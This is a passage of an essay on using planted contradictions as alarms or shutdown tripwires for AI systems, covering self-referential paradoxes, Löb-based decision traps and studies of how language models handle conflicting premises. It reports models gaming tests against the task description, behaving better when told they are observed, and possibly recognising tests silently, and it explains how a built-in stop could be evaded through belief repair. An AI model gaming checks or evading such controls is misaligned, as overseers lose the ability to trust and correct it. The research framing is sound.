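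An alarm that responded to every reported conflict would therefore go off often, and many of the alarms would be false. Suppose that 10 tasks in 1,000 contain a conflict. At the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard would find about six of them and also flag about 59 of the 990 sound tasks, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Some of the false alarms in the experiment may have been real conflicts that nobody had noticed. If tasks without a verdict from SpecGuard were held back too, the alarm would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. That might be acceptable if a person only has to glance at each task, but not if each alarm shuts the system down.

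Misconduct is also harder to identify when the conflict is accidental. If a project's description is out of date and the tests are correct, an agent that follows the tests is doing what a sensible programmer would do. ImpossibleBench avoids this doubt by telling agents that the description comes first, but ordinary users often give no such instruction. When the agent has no clear rule to break, a pass shows only that it followed the tests rather than the description.

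These problems affect a planted contradiction much less. The operator knows where it is and can state the rule in advance, so a violation is clear. A person should answer a system that reports a conflict, and only a system that hides one should lose its access, because shutting down every system that reports a conflict would remove the honest ones first.

### Conflicts that the system recognises

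A system might detect that somebody has planted a contradiction and behave well only for that reason. Its good behaviour would then provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Ghosh's results show that signs of observation can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Sonnet 5.5 violated the description on 22 of 60 one-off tasks under the standard instructions. Adding one sentence changed the number:

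| Added sentence | Violations in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| A rule against this kind of violation | 1 |

The last sentence mentions no observer, so part of the effect could come from making the rules clearer. Ghosh also described one of the agent's tools as unrecorded, to see whether the agent would shift its violations to that tool. It did not, but only four violations remained by then.

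Only one of 570 transcripts under the standard instructions contained a remark that the task looked like a test. But the transcripts left out the models' private reasoning, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 wrote almost nothing else before submitting their code, so they could have recognised many of the tasks as tests without leaving any sign of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable, and that readers should take into account the findings on whether it knows it is being evaluated.

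This objection is less serious because contradictions also occur innocently in ordinary work. If they didn't, each one would be an obvious trap. An operator can reuse a real contradiction, such as a faulty test from GitHub, and the system can't easily tell whether anyone is watching. A cautious system would then have to treat every contradiction as a possible trap and follow the rules each time. It could still misbehave on tasks without contradictions, where this method gives the operator no information.

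## Do any paradoxes still defeat a tolerant logic?

Paraconsistent logics seem to rule out tripwires that break a system, because they limit what follows from a statement and its denial. But some paradoxes involve no denial, so this limit may not stop them.

### Curry's paradox

Suppose a visitor leaves the household assistant a note that reads, "If this note is true, the house is on fire." The American logician Haskell Curry published the first paradox of this kind in 1942. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sets out the argument in six steps. With N for the note, they are:

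1. Suppose that N is true.
2. If N is true, the house is on fire. (From line 1, because this is the content of N.)
3. The house is on fire. (From lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)
4. If N is true, the house is on fire. (Lines 1 to 3 derived the fire from the supposition that N is true, so this holds without the supposition.)
5. N is true. (Line 4 is the same sentence as N.)
6. The house is on fire. (From lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens.)

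The word "not" appears nowhere, and any other statement could replace the one about the fire. The assistant also doesn't have to believe the note at the start. To exploit explosion, an attacker has to get the assistant to store both a statement and its denial, but here the note only has to exist and the assistant has to reason about whether it is true.

The philosopher Peter Geach wrote in 1955 that nobody could solve this problem just by adopting "a queer sort of negation", and that the rules for "if" would have to change. In the same year Arthur Prior explained how the paradox relates to the liar. If we read "not-A" as "if A, then the house is on fire", the liar sentence turns into N. Explosion lets us conclude that the house is on fire from A and not-A, and modus ponens lets us conclude the same from A and "if A, then the house is on fire". A logic that gives up explosion but keeps modus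 ponens blocks only the first inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several prominent paraconsistent logics can handle the liar but prove every statement once sentences like N are available.

### Changing the rules for "if"

One escape is to use an "if" that doesn't support modus ponens, like the one in the Logic of Paradox (LP). Let "the house is on fire" be false only (f), and let N be both true and false (b). In LP, "if N, then the house is on fire" means "not-N or the house is on fire". Not-N is b, and "b or f" is b, so the sentence has the same value as N, as it should. Lines 4 and 5 have the acceptable value b, but line 6 is f, so the last step fails. The drawback, which LP users already face, is that the assistant can't conclude that Ada needs the car.

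The other escape keeps modus ponens and drops a rule called contraction, which lets a reasoner count two uses of an assumption as one. The argument uses line 1 twice, once to get line 2 and again to get from line 2 to the fire. Without contraction, lines 1 to 3 establish only "if N is true, then if N is true, the house is on fire". That is a different sentence from N, so line 5 doesn't follow. (A milder version accepts line 3 but rejects line 4, on the grounds that deriving B from A isn't always enough to establish "if A then B".)

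People rely on contraction without noticing it. Suppose the assistant knows two things:

- If Ada has the car, she is at work.
- If Ada has the car, then if she is at work, Ben walks home.

Most people would conclude that if Ada has the car, Ben walks home. But the reasoning uses "Ada has the car" twice, once with each rule, so a reasoner without contraction can't reach that conclusion.

Dropping contraction in its simplest form may not be enough, as the three-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz shows. Its values are 0, ½ and 1, and "if A then B" has the value 1 − A + B, or 1 if that sum is larger than 1. If the fire has the value 0, the visitor's note must have a value v with v = 1 − v, so it gets ½, like the liar. Now let the note read, "If this note is true, then if this note is true, the house is on fire." The note and its content should have the same value, but they never do:

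| Value given to the note | Value of its content |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The values match only if the house is on fire. The logician Moh Shaw-Kwei found this problem in 1954. If we allow every value between 0 and 1, the longer note gets ⅔ and we no longer have to conclude that the house is on fire.

A designer can also keep the logic unchanged and restrict talk about truth. Lines 2 and 5 rely on the assistant treating "N is true" and N as interchangeable, even though N is about itself. In Alfred Tarski's theory, a language can describe truth only for sentences at a lower level, so nobody can state N in it. Curry's paradox would then give the assistant no reason to abandon classical logic. But the assistant would have trouble with some innocent remarks, such as Ada's "Everything I tell you is true", which applies to itself. Many programs avoid the paradox without a theory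 of truth, because they store a note as text and have no rule for turning "this text is true" into a new belief.

Curry's paradox defeats some paraconsistent logics, but an attacker can use it only against a system that combines self-reference, unrestricted rules for truth and an "if" whose rules allow the paradox to be derived.

### Löb's theorem

If we replace "true" with "provable", the paradox turns into a theorem. The mathematician Martin Löb proved it in 1955 for formal systems that include enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. It applies to any statement X:

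If the system can prove "if X is provable, then X", it can prove X.

With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□X → X) → □X.

According to the theorem, a system can prove "if X is provable, then X" only when it can already prove X, even though one would hope that everything a system proves is true. If X is a contradiction, the conditional amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a consistent system can't prove it, which is Gödel's result about consistency.

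The proof uses a sentence much like the visitor's note. Let L be "If L is provable, then X", and suppose the system can prove "if X is provable, then X".

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then X".
2. The system can also check the proof of L, so it can prove "L is provable".
3. Putting these together, it can prove X.
4. By the starting assumption, if X is provable, then X. So if L is provable, then X.
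5. Line 4 is L itself, and the system has now proved it. So L is provable, and X follows.

Löb reported that a referee of his paper, now known to be the logician Leon Henkin, had noticed that the same method produces a paradox in ordinary language, which is the six-line argument about the note. The theorem itself is not a paradox, because a consistent system can meet the theorem's condition only for some statements. But it still causes problems for an agent that reasons about its own decisions.

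### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. One of its examples is an agent that knows its own source code and chooses like this:

```
search for a proof of a sentence of the form
    "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"
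if a proof turns up with x greater than y: take $5
otherwise: take $10
```

The agent should never find such a proof, because the $10 bill is worth more. But let S be the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
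4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half is true too. (In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false.)
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. The agent's own logic can carry out lines 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because S is true and the proof is correct. The agent's beliefs never contain a contradiction, so being able to tolerate contradictions makes no difference. Relevant logics block this version of the argument by rejecting the rule in line 4, but they reject it because of how they treat "if".

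Casper describes a more general form of the trap, involving an agent that always acts as a proof predicts and whose logic can prove this fact. A proof that the agent will take some action would make it take that action, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof for any action. The proof has the same effect whether the agent finds it or an adversary presents it. An operator could, in principle, hand such an agent a proof that it will switch itself off. However, the agent obeys only the first such proof, because it knows that the actions exclude each other. The operator's proof would therefore fail if the agent's own search found a proof for another action first.

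Demski and Garrabrant discuss several repairs. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the surroundings are harder to predict, that proof gets longer, while the length of the misleading proof hardly changes.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour also often fails. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to end badly, because it would be damaged if it went there. It may keep going left for that reason alone, whatever is on the right path.

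A better repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. The agent will then make some bad choices, and what it learns can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, so the agent would learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though nobody would hire a guard who planned to steal.

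The last repair is to add a rule that if the agent ever proves it won't take an action, it takes that action at once. As long as its logic is consistent, the agent can never prove in advance which bill it will leave behind, so the argument above no longer works. The rule seems to have no downside, because a consistent agent never applies it.

### The Troll Bridge

The cost appears in another problem that Casper reports. An agent has to cross a river. Swimming is worth 0 and walking over the bridge is worth 1, but a troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and then the agent loses something. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons as follows:

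1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, the bridge blows up.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I would do that only if I had also proved that crossing pays, or if I had proved that I wouldn't cross and was defying the proof. In either case, what I have proved conflicts with the fact that I cross, so my logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
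5. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion.

The agent swims. If its logic is consistent, the bridge would have held.

This agent is certain of the explosion and doesn't weigh the risk, though an agent that can't prove its own consistency might have good reason to be careful here. Casper points out that it would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.0001 and it had initially put the chance of one at 1 in 10,000. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll counts a random crossing as a bad reason. A good record may not help either, because an agent that learns from experience could cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

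In the known repair, the agent keeps what it expects would happen if it crossed separate from what its logic derives by supposing that it does cross. In line 2, it can then suppose that it has a proof that crossing leads to disaster and still expect crossing to turn out well. That expectation would be a good reason to cross, so the agent could cross without its logic being inconsistent, and line 3 doesn't follow.

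But the agent now needs another source for its expectations, and nobody has fully worked out what it should be. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people take the $10 without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, and conclude that researchers don't yet understand something about how people make this decision.

Casper thinks that traps like these could manipulate an agent or keep it away from certain actions. But the agent keeps running in both cases, accepting the smaller sum in one and swimming in the other. To use the Troll Bridge, an operator would also have to read the agent's code and be able to destroy whatever the agent wanted to cross, and an operator with that much control could close the bridge instead.

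### Probabilities for sentences about themselves

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid some of these difficulties. An agent that must prove its actions meet a standard also runs into Löb's theorem when it tries to show that it will keep its present properties as it changes. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic agents, and they sketch some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. But a probabilistic agent still faces the Troll Bridge problem if it is fully confident in whatever it can prove.

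Probabilities make self-reference much less of a problem. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a method that gives every mathematical statement a probability and updates it each day as new proofs come in. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

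Now consider the sentence "On day n, this sentence has a probability below 80%." If its probability on that day is 95%, it is false, and if its probability is 10%, it is true. Any clear verdict is wrong. Write χₙ for the sentence about day n and Pₙ for the probabilities on that day. For any threshold p between 0 and 1, the sentence is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

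Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n grows.

With a threshold of 80%, the probabilities settle ever closer to 80%.

Trading pushes the price toward 80 cents. If the price were clearly below that, the share would be certain to pay $1, so traders would buy and the price would rise. If it were clearly above, the share would be worthless, so they would sell and the price would fall. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The rules make each trader's orders change gradually with the price, so there is a point at which buying and selling balance. The liar program in the first section had no such point because it could only jump between two values.

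Given a sequence of programs that never halt, the method also learns to expect that they won't finish within any computable number of steps, though it can't always become certain that such a program will run forever. An AI system with this ability could abandon a hopeless calculation because it recognised the type, instead of running it until a fixed limit.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, lists the method's drawbacks. The method uses resources inefficiently, most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it isn't a procedure for making decisions. It is also unclear whether it produces sensible beliefs about impossible situations, which an agent at the Troll Bridge would need. The theorems assume that the incoming statements are consistent, so although logical induction can handle a troublesome self-referential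 sentence, Ada and Ben's calendar still needs a paraconsistent logic or some form of repair.

### Choosing where a reasoner breaks

Nobody meant the agents above to fail. A designer could also build a breaking point into a tolerant reasoner on purpose, using what are known as logics of formal inconsistency. These add a marker, °, to the language. °A means "A is consistent", or roughly that A is a statement about which the reasoner may argue classically. In such a logic, A and not-A together are harmless, but the marker makes them explode. *Logics of formal inconsistency arising from systems of fuzzy logic* (2013) gives the rule as

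°A, A, ¬A ⊢ B,

where ⊢ means "entail" and B is any statement. Logicians call this gentle explosion.

The idea comes from Newton da Costa. *Towards an efficient prover for the C1 paraconsistent logic* (2012) explains that his logic C₁ treats °A as an abbreviation for "not (A and not-A)". This formula isn't a law of C₁, so asserting it about a particular statement adds information. The definition would be useless in LP, where the formula always has an acceptable value and so can't distinguish one statement from another.

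Carnielli and Marcos instead make the marker a basic part of the language and don't define it in terms of "not" and "and". They call a logic a C-system if it adds such a marker to the part of an ordinary logic that doesn't involve "not". The logic mbC is often considered the simplest logic of formal inconsistency. *From inconsistency to incompatibility* (2022) describes it as the classical rules for "and", "or" and "if", plus the law "A or not-A" and gentle explosion.

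The marker is easy to add to the three values of LP:

| A | not-A | °A |
|---|---|---|
| t | f | t |
| b | b | f |
| f | t | t |

A and not-A are both acceptable only in the middle row, where °A is false. No row makes all three acceptable, so the inference to B has no counterexample.

This marker is useful to designers because it restores reasoning by elimination, which LP loses. If "the keys are in the kitchen" is marked as consistent, the marker rules out the value b, so the assistant can again conclude that the keys are in the car. But if somebody then reports that the keys are in the kitchen after all, the assistant can prove that the house is on fire, because once it reasons classically about a statement, any conclusion follows from a contradiction about that statement.

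The marker also lets the assistant report a conflict in its own language. If the dentist entry has the value b, "the dentist entry is not consistent" is true, and the assistant can store that sentence and act on it. Carnielli and Marcos illustrate how informative a conflict can be with the example of an investigator who asks two people whether Dick lives in Arizona. If they disagree, the investigator knows that one of them is wrong, whereas if they agree, both might be wrong.

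The designer builds in a breaking point by marking one statement. Let R be "The assistant has permission to act", and let D be "The dentist's appointment is on Tuesday." At installation the designer stores R and its mark, °R, but leaves D unmarked.

| Stored statements | What follows |
|---|---|
| R, °R, D | Ordinary conclusions |
| R, °R, D, ¬D | Ordinary conclusions, and a conflict about the dentist |
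| R, °R, ¬R | Every statement |

Ada and Ben can disagree about the dentist for years, but once the operator adds ¬R, the assistant can prove anything. As with any explosion, whether the assistant then stops depends on how its program uses proofs. To make it stop, the designer has to ensure beforehand that it refuses any action it can prove dangerous and searches thoroughly enough to find those proofs.

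A line of code that halts the program whenever R is denied would do the same job more simply. But the explosion makes every conclusion the assistant draws with that logic useless, so the assistant can't use the same logic to reason its way around the stop. Deleting any one of the three statements ends the explosion, however. A program that revises its beliefs would delete one automatically, and an adaptive logic that treated °R as an assumption would withdraw it when a contradiction appeared. The designer would therefore have to protect R, °R and ¬R from the repairs the assistant makes everywhere else. The operator would also need to control who can enter ¬R, or anyone could stop the assistant.

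A language model has no list of statements to which its developers could add °R. They would have to find or train one internal pattern that stood for R and another for the marker. They would also have to make a denial of R disrupt everything the model did afterwards, while the many other contradictions in its input did no harm. Casper suggests that teaching may be the most promising way to give a system the flaws behind the five-and-ten problem and the Troll Bridge, but warns that the result may not be stable. He reports no attempt to do this.

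Developers could instead keep the logic outside the network. The model would propose actions, and a separate program that stored R and °R would have to approve each one. Adding ¬R would then block every proposal, however capable the model was, as long as it had no other way to act.

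## Do contradictory statements break language models?

A language model has no rule of explosion for a contradiction to trigger, but contradictory text might still disrupt it in other ways, such as making it write nonsense or stop halfway through a reply. In a simple test reported in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) told three small models, Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, that John is taller than Mary and that Mary is taller than John, then asked them who is taller. All three answered "John".

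The household assistant could respond to its conflicting calendar entries in four ways, and a language model has the same four options here:

| Response | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
| Breaking | No answer, nonsense, or a conclusion about something unrelated |
| Ignoring | "John." |
| Working around | "John used to be taller, but Mary is taller now." |
| Reporting | "Those two statements can't both be true." |

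All three models ignored the conflict in their visible replies. A model might detect the conflict internally and still answer "John", but a person or program relying on the answer gets no warning.

Ruddell says the models went by whichever claim came first, but one prompt can't establish that. John is also a man's name, and a model trained on human writing might expect the man to be taller. Swapping the names would test this. The question also assumes that one of them is taller. Ruddell founded a company that sells assessments based on this research, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

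### A chain with one step denied

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid made the conflict harder to see. Their problems have this form:

- Fact: A is true.
- Rules: If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
- Denial: C is false.
- Question: Is F true?

The model has to answer True, False or Indeterminate. The fact and the first two rules imply C, which contradicts the denial, and Islam and colleagues count only Indeterminate as correct. They denied C instead of F so that a model couldn't find the conflict just by comparing the denial with the question. They also replaced the letters with random strings, so knowledge of the world couldn't help. Each problem included at least one irrelevant rule.

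The experiment covered sixteen open-weight models. Seven were instruction-tuned, meaning here that they were trained to follow instructions and expected to answer directly, and the other nine were reasoning models. When a problem contained only the chain, all seven instruction-tuned models got everything right, even at 128 steps. Large numbers of irrelevant rules lowered some models' scores, to 80% at worst. With a denial added, all seven failed almost completely on chains of five steps. The five smaller models got none of their 40 problems right. The two larger models had 320 problems each, and Gemma 3 27B got none right while Mistral Small 3.2 got one.

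The reasoning models did better, but none came close to the 95% that Islam and colleagues had set as their standard for reliability:

| Reasoning model | Answered Indeterminate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 52.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.5% |
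| Gemma 4 12B | 7.5% |

Each model was tested on only 40 problems, so most of these figures could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, and the ranking of the models means little.

The instruction-tuned models usually answered True, as they would have without the denial. That isn't explosion, which would use the denial to prove F and could just as easily prove that F is false.

It doesn't look like repair either. To repair its beliefs, a reasoner would have to give up one of the statements. If it gave up the fact or one of the first two rules, F would no longer follow and the answer would be Indeterminate. If it gave up the denial, True would be right, so a single True answer doesn't rule out this kind of repair. But the standard theory of belief revision gives priority to the newest statement, and the smaller instruction-tuned models scored zero even when the denial came last.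 The simplest explanation is that they followed the chain to its end and answered, and judging by their visible replies, they ignored the conflict.

This conclusion depends on how the models interpreted the task. The prompt limited them to the rules provided but didn't specify which label to choose if the rules conflicted. A model could have detected the conflict and still answered True because F follows from the rules in classical logic. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that True was the correct answer to every problem without a contradiction, so a general tendency to answer True could have contributed to the zeros.

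Another weakness of the comparison between the two kinds of model is that the instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, while most of the reasoning models could write 8,192. Some of the difference in results may come from having room to work through the chain, not from training. An answer of Indeterminate is also ambiguous. The model may be reporting the conflict, or it may have worked around it by dropping a rule and finding that the rest didn't settle F. The written reasoning might show which, but Islam and colleagues leave that analysis for later.

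The best place for the denial varied by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 90% right when the denial came after the chain and 55% when it came before. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did better when the denial came first. Anyone who wanted a model to detect a planted contradiction would have to test where to put it.

Islam and colleagues also ran Phi-4-reasoning-plus on a smaller computer, where a shortage of memory, not the contradictions, stopped it on many problems. It could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, and it hit that limit on 33 of the 40 contradictory problems and on 17 of 20 long chains without a contradiction. With four times as much room, it answered all 40 contradictory problems, though often wrongly.

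Ganguly and colleagues trained a small model to find inconsistent premises with a theorem prover. It did better than the models that scored zero, although it has about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), fewer than most of those models have.

### Circular statements that have a solution

Sentences that refer to their own truth pose a different problem. The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, while "This sentence is true" has two, since it could be either. A circle of statements can also have exactly one solution. Here is an example from Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, with names added:

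- Ada says that Ben's statement is true.
- Ben says that the plumber's statement is false.
- The plumber says that Ada's statement is false and Ben's is true.

Guessing a statement's truth value and then checking the guess works better than following the references one at a time, because the references are circular. Ada's statement depends on Ben's, Ben's depends on the plumber's, and the plumber's depends on both of the others.

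1. Suppose Ada's statement is false. Then Ben's is false too, so the plumber's is true. But the plumber says that Ben's statement is true, and it isn't. This guess fails.
2. Suppose Ada's statement is true. Then Ben's is true, so the plumber's is false. The plumber says that Ada's statement is false, which is wrong, so the plumber's statement is indeed false. Everything fits.

A model that calls these statements inconsistent is reporting a contradiction that isn't there, which Bae calls a phantom paradox.

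Bae gave 56 circles of this kind, each with four to six statements and in two wordings, to four open models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The prompt defined "inconsistent" as meaning that no assignment of values satisfied all the conditions.

To find out whether the circle itself caused the errors, Bae built two other versions of each problem. The "grounded twin" breaks the circle by replacing some of the references with fixed values. In the example, replacing the plumber's two claims with "false" and "true" would be enough. The plumber's statement is then false because one half of it is false, so Ben's is true and therefore Ada's is too. The solution is the same, but a reader can now reach it one step at a time. The "constraint twin" keeps all the original conditions but writes them as formulas about named variables, without mentioning truth.

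These are the combined results for the four models:

| Verdict | Circular | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31.9% | 72.3% | 17.9% |
| Wrongly called inconsistent | 45.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| Another wrong answer | 16.7% | 13.2% | 62.9% |
| No usable verdict | 6.0% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

The models wrongly reported a contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular version than for the grounded twin. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because the constraint twins were even harder and the models seldom called them inconsistent. Their usual mistake on those was saying that the conditions left the answer open. Bae concludes that models treat a circle of truth claims as a sign of contradiction if they can't settle it by following the references. This rule of thumb is reasonable for the liar sentence but wrong for all 56 of these problems.

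The effect was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 11.6 for Qwen and the smaller Llama. The smaller Llama's result could be due to chance. That model also called 49 of its 112 grounded twins inconsistent, so it seems to have used the label freely.

Odd text can also confuse language models, whatever its logic. Bae therefore looked for grounded versions whose wording was about as predictable to each model as the circular one, and the gap between the two was 37.1 points. This check is not fully independent of the original comparison, because in 159 of 171 cases the matching version was the original grounded twin. But this also means the original twins were already a fair comparison in those cases.

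Bae also tested single sentences that refer to themselves. Qwen correctly called every version of the liar paradox inconsistent. It was also right about every self-referring sentence whose truth value could be worked out step by step, so self-reference alone didn't cause errors. But it wrongly called a sentence inconsistent whenever "false" was the only consistent value and couldn't be reached step by step.

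The closest thing to a breakdown in this study was a reply without a usable verdict. Bae required each reply to end with exactly one line containing a label. For the circular problems, 27 of 448 replies failed this test, compared with 1 of 448 for the grounded twins. The failure rate was higher for the constraint twins, at 23 of 224, even though they contain no claims about truth. The failures seem to depend on how much searching a problem requires, rather than on circular truth claims. Of the 27 failures on circular problems, 18 came from Qwen, which was also the most accurate of the four models.

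Across the whole study, 148 of 3,286 replies had no usable verdict. Bae cut replies off at 4,096 tokens, and 132 replies reached that limit, so most of the replies without a verdict were probably unfinished. This doesn't settle whether paradoxes make models write for longer. A stricter rule about the format of the last line raises the count from 148 to 229, but it rejects verdicts followed by a stray full stop, and a stray full stop is hardly evidence that a model broke down.

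The most common response to these circles was a false report of inconsistency. The model kept working and gave a clear answer, but the answer was wrong. Such false reports make a signalling tripwire less reliable. The models called 64% of the circles with no solution inconsistent, but also 43% of those with at least one. If half the circles that an operator used were real paradoxes, about three in five of the models' reports of inconsistency would be correct, which is only a little better than chance.

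Individual verdicts are also unstable. When Bae reran 256 of the problems one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of the labels stayed the same. The gap between circular problems and their grounded twins barely changed, from 27.3 points to 30.5 on the same problems, so the average is much more reliable than any one answer.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Researchers can read those numbers in an open model. Bae took true and false arithmetic statements, averaged the numbers for each kind, and used the difference between the averages as a "truth direction". A new statement's position along this direction gives a score for how closely its numbers resemble those of the true statements.

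Bae measured the scores at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the grounded twins, true items outscored false ones in 69–85% of comparisons, depending on the model. In the circular problems, they did so in only 44–51%, close to the 50% expected if the scores were pure noise. The models had some internal trace of the right answer to the grounded twins, but this method detected none for the circular problems.

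Bae's other measurements count against the idea that a model reports a contradiction because it can't find an answer. The constraint twins left almost no trace of the answer either (52–60%), yet the models rarely called them inconsistent. The trace also nearly disappeared in grounded twins that took more than one step to settle, but the gap in false reports was the same for those problems as for the easier ones, at 31.0 points.

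Bae had also expected the internal numbers to keep changing more in the later layers when a circle stayed unresolved, loosely like the liar program, which flips between true and false and never settles. On average, though, the changes were no larger than for the grounded twins. The measurement covers only the models' first reading of the circle, not the reasoning they write out afterward.

The models that answered "John" raise the opposite question of whether a model can register that something is impossible and still answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, but models sometimes reply that it is 0. Another asks for the result of code that checks whether a number starts with the character "1". The code produces an error because the check works only on text,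 but models sometimes reply "True".

Du and Hu compared models' internal numbers for impossible questions with those for similar, answerable ones. They found a single direction in these numbers that separated the two kinds of question before the model wrote anything. Impossible questions scored higher along this direction than answerable ones in about 94% of comparisons, averaged over eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. So the models' internal states contained information that something was wrong, at least in a form that a simple test could detect.

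Du and Hu conclude that the models recognise impossible questions but that this recognition has little connection to the mechanism for refusing, which would explain why they answer anyway. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found that one internal direction largely controls those refusals. If models used the same mechanism for impossible questions, the direction that represents impossibility should nearly match the refusal direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average was 0.087. The angle was much the same in models not yet trained to follow instructions, so that training probably didn't cause the separation.

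They also tested whether the impossibility direction affects behaviour. Adding a small amount of it to the internal state of Mistral-7B made the model switch from answering a coding question to treating it as invalid in 2.1% of the relevant cases. Adding a large amount raised this to 35.4%, while random directions did almost nothing. Subtracting the impossibility direction made the model more willing to answer. A language model helped label these replies, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

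The result concerns questions that break a rule of mathematics, and it may not carry over to pairs of statements that contradict each other. If it does, a contradiction could still be detectable in a model's internal values even when the model's reply ignores it. An operator with access to those values could connect an alarm to them, so a signalling tripwire would work even on a model that never mentions conflicts.

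Ruddell looked for an alarm of this kind by giving models an arithmetic problem along with a misleading definition that led to the wrong answer. In Phi-3-mini, a measure of how sharply the internal state was changing rose 57 tokens before the model committed to the wrong answer. Generating those tokens would take a second or two on an ordinary graphics card, long enough for a program to block an action. But when the model chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, the warning appeared in only 17 of 50 runs. There was no warning in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Du and Hu could steer a Mistral-7B model with a direction they found inside it, so a missing warning may only mean that the operator measured the wrong thing. Ruddell has not published his formula, so others can't easily check how much the results depend on it.

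### Training a model on a contradiction

In all these experiments the contradiction is in the prompt, and the model is free to disregard it. A developer could instead try to train a contradiction into the model. In *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object*, Amouhadi (2026) did this on a small scale by training Llama-3.1-8B on 110 examples that described an invented object, Artifact Alpha, as both a square and a circle. He then asked the trained model and the original about the object in several ways, such as whether it was a square, a circle or both, and collected 500 replies from each.

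| Reply | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chose square or circle | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Suggested a shape that combines them | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 87.4% | 68.2% |

The combined shapes show one way to work around a contradiction. A cylinder of the right height looks like a circle from above and a square from the side, so each description is partly right. Choosing one shape ignores half of what was in the training examples. The last row includes replies that accepted both descriptions, evasive replies, and replies that matched none of Amouhadi's keywords. It covers most of the replies in both columns, so the study measures a shift between two minority responses.

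Drawing on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Amouhadi interprets the shift as a loss of creativity, in which the model falls back on dogma instead of inventing a new concept. The shift could also be an effect of word frequency. The training examples repeated "square" and "circle" many times and presumably never mentioned cylinders, so they would have made those two words more likely in any reply about the object.

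The important result for a breaking tripwire is that explosion didn't happen. The trained model kept replying to questions about the artifact, and many of its replies were one-sided. But Amouhadi asked only about that object, so we can't tell whether the training also damaged the model's other answers. A developer who wanted to implant a weakness would need to know that, since the weakness should do no harm in ordinary use.

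### Newer and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small by the standards of late 2026, though size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Bae's study the largest model by far, Llama-3.3-70B, was much more prone to phantom paradoxes than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, and in the chain experiment the instruction-tuned models with 24 and 27 billion parameters did no better than the small ones. But those models are much weaker than the strongest commercial systems, which have also had far more training in reasoning. Islam and colleagues list tests of such systems first in their future work.

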